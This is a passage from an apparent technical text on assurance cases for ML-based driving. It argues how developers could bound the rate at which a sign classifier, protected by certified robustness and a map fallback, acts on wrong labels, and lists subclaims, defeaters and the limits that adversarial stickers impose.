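A confidence argument gives reasons to believe this implication. It must show that the sample can reveal the relevant faults and represents the inputs in use. It must also show that the measured quantity is related to the required probability, and that the result extends to untested inputs, including those that fail for reasons nobody has thought of.

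SMIRK's evidence on false braking is weak on the first of these points. Only scripted objects appear in the simulator, so the tests cannot show whether the system would brake for a dog or a rubbish bin. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their examples of non-pedestrian objects vary very little.

An experiment by Burton and colleagues shows that a weakness can go unnoticed in a test score. They trained a network to detect pedestrians in street photographs, then masked the lower half of each detected person. One of the network's internal features was active in 85% of the unmasked images but only 5% of the masked ones. The network had evidently learned to rely on legs, which a pushchair or street furniture can hide. Counting missed pedestrians would not have revealed this reliance.

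Burton and colleagues also assessed a verification method that searches the area around an image for adversarial examples. The search is exhaustive within that area, but it applies only to the images that the developers select. They found no clear way to infer the network's performance on all inputs from such results.

Certified accuracy measured offline has the same limitation. With run-time certification, developers can show without a sample that no attack within the budget changed an accepted label, but they still need a sample to estimate how often accepted labels would have been wrong without an attack.

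Some uncertainty will remain even with good confidence arguments. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) analyse its causes and propose extensions to conventional safety methods. They expect a combination of these to "go some way" towards closing the assurance gap between AI-based and conventional safety-critical systems.

### A top claim for the sign classifier

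An argument for the sign classifier could start from the following claim. The numbers in the claim and its evidence are illustrative.

> On the specified roads, the car acts on a wrong label in at most one of every 1,000 sign encounters, even under the stated attacks.

The stated attacks are all the ways to change a crop by at most 0.141 in ℓ2 norm. The car uses the label predicted for the first crop whose certified radius is at least 0.141. If it finds none in time, it uses the label stored in its map. Wrong labels from either source count as errors in the claim.

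By the acceptance rule, an accepted label can be wrong only if the classifier misreads the unaltered crop. A label from the map can be wrong only if the map is. Therefore

share of encounters with a wrong label ≤ e + m,

where e is the share of encounters in which the classifier would misread at least one unaltered crop, and m is the share in which the map is wrong. The definition of e has to say "at least one" because an attacker may be able to make the car abstain on the correctly read crops and accept the misread one.

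The sum does not include the abstention rate. An attacker can choose where the car uses the map by forcing abstentions, but this does not make the map wrong in more places. The bound would hold even if the car abstained on every sign, provided that the fallback could serve every car at once, as a map can.

The bound is an average over all encounters, so it doesn't show that the car is safe at junctions where the map is wrong. The claim would still be true if an attacker made the car act wrongly at every sign in those places.

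To reach the target of 0.1%, the developers might allow 0.04% for e and 0.05% for m, and keep 0.01% in reserve. If they showed each bound with 95% confidence, they could be only 90% confident that both held. To be 95% confident in both, they must show each with 97.5% confidence. That requires about 9,200 encounters in which the classifier misreads no crop, and about 7,400 in which the map is never wrong.

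If the classifier misreads 5% of unaltered signs and the map is wrong at 5% of them, as in earlier examples, the bound is 10%, a hundred times the target. The argument's logic still holds, but the evidence for its claim is missing.

### Six subclaims and their defeaters

The top claim depends on six subclaims. The last column shows whether each is a matter of proof, statistics or judgement.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption | Strongest defeater | Kind |
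|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack set is justified | Security analysis and attempted break-ins | Attackers keep to the budget | A sticker on the sign | Judgement |
| The certifier is sound as implemented | Machine-checked proof, a check that allows for rounding, code tests | The car runs the code and weights that the developers checked | An adversarial example inside a certified radius | Proof for the method, judgement for code and hardware |
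| Accepted labels equal clean labels | Proof of the acceptance rule | The attack does not move the crop | A change to the frame that shifts the detector's box | Proof |
| The clean error rate is at most 0.04% | 9,200 new encounters with no misread crop | The encounters are independent and representative | A type of sign or weather missing from the sample | Statistics, with judgement about the sample |
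| The fallback is safe if the car abstains on every sign | 7,400 encounters with forced abstention and no wrong label | Map errors do not become more common | New roadworks | Statistics, with judgement about future changes |
| Monitoring shows when an assumption fails | Trials with deliberately introduced faults | Every failure leaves a recorded trace | A wrong label that has a certificate | Statistics for the tested faults, judgement for others |

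The first subclaim needs defending even without stickers, because it relies on some other check to catch larger changes to the crop.

For the second subclaim, the developers could reuse the weight-rescaling test that exposed the programming error in Leino and colleagues' certifier. If rescaling produces many more certificates, the program is faulty. Passing the test does not prove the code is correct, but a failure would undercut every claim that depends on the certificates.

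The argument assumes a deterministic certifier, such as one based on a Lipschitz bound. A smoothed classifier can issue a false certificate with probability up to α for each crop. With 30 crops per encounter and α = 0.001, this could raise the bound by as much as 3 percentage points, which is thirty times the target. To fit within the reserve of 0.01%, α would have to be at most about three in a million.

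The proof behind the third subclaim compares two versions of the same crop. In the car, a detector chooses where to crop the frame. A faint change to the frame might move the detector's box by a pixel, which shifts every edge in the crop. If this shift changes 200 of the 3,072 values by 0.5 each, the ℓ2 distance is about 7, or 50 times the budget. The developers must either limit the claim to attackers who alter the crop after the detector draws its box, or prove that the box cannot move.

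SMIRK's construction worker is relevant to the fourth subclaim because an average error rate can hide a much higher rate in a rare group. If temporary signs at roadworks make up 1% of the 9,200 encounters, the sample contains only 92 of them. Even if the classifier misread none of these, its true error rate on such signs could be as high as 4%. The overall bound could then fail in a region where roadworks were much more common.

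The fifth subclaim needs measurements because a driverless car cannot rely, as SMIRK's safety case does, on a judgement that somebody will take over in time. The subclaim also covers only wrong labels, so it leaves out a collision in which the car slows down while waiting for an answer and another vehicle hits it from behind. The developers need a separate claim about collisions that the fallback may cause.

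Monitoring could compare each accepted label with the map. Suppose the map is wrong at one sign in 2,000, and a sticker causes an accepted wrong label at one in 100,000. Only about one disagreement in 51 would then be due to a sticker, so somebody would have to look at the pictures to identify it. The top claim may be false until they do. Monitoring limits how long the car relies on a failed assumption, but doesn't prevent wrong labels before the failure is discovered.

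### Confidence in the argument as a whole

One defeater per subclaim is only a start. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) lists six published assurance cases with between 45 and 153 defeaters each. Five of the cases report between 7 and 37 residual defeaters each.

Some methods use a program to calculate assessors' confidence in the top claim of such an argument as a single number. The assessors state how strongly they believe each piece of evidence and how much it supports the claim above it. Diemert and Weber estimate that applying these methods to an argument of about 350 elements would take between 13 and 26 hours, depending on the method.

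They assumed five minutes for each judgement about a piece of evidence and did not time any assessors. These judgements account for 11 of the 13 hours in the fastest method. Five minutes may be enough to check that somebody approved a document, but not to review a certifier's code or the selection of 9,200 encounters.

The single number would also be hard to interpret. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the six subclaims, confidence that all six hold could be as low as 70%. The 95% for the clean error rate might come from a sampling calculation, while the 95% for the attack set could only be an opinion about what attackers will do. An assessor would give a regulator more information by reporting the six results separately and stating what kind of support each has.

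### How a sticker narrows the claim

Suppose the developers had first written the top claim to cover anyone who tampers with a sign or its picture. The earlier example of a sticker over 5% of the picture has an ℓ2 size of about 6.2 on the 32 by 32 crop. That is 44 times the budget, so the acceptance rule does not apply.

The possibility of this sticker undercuts the subclaim that accepted labels equal clean labels. If the car accepted wrong labels for signs with stickers during a road test, that result would be a rebutting defeater for the subclaim.

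They might try to keep the broad claim by arguing that stickers are rare. If a share s of all encounters involves a sign with a sticker, the bound becomes e + m + s, and s can use only the reserve of 0.01%. In the earlier example of 500 cars that meet 30,000 signs an hour, this allows three such encounters an hour. One sticker at a junction that four of the cars pass each hour would exceed that limit. The share could also grow quickly once people learned that the attack worked.

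The developers therefore have to narrow the claim:

> On the specified roads, the car acts on a wrong label in at most one in 1,000 sign encounters, provided nobody has altered the physical signs. This remains true even if an attacker changes each crop by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.141 after the detector has drawn its boxes.

This version is defensible if the evidence for the other subclaims holds up, but it leaves out stickers, the easiest attack to carry out from the roadside. To cover them, the car could also require each crop to pass the run-time version of double masking. The sum e + m would then apply to signs with one sticker of limited size, and e would count the unaltered signs that double masking misreads.

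That error rate is currently far too high. Saxena and colleagues tested double masking on German signs, and it misread 6.3% of unaltered images even after training with masks, while the allowance for e is 0.04%. The car would also have to classify 666 copies of each crop before the next frame arrived. Neither proof would cover an attack that combined a sticker with a faint change to the rest of the crop.
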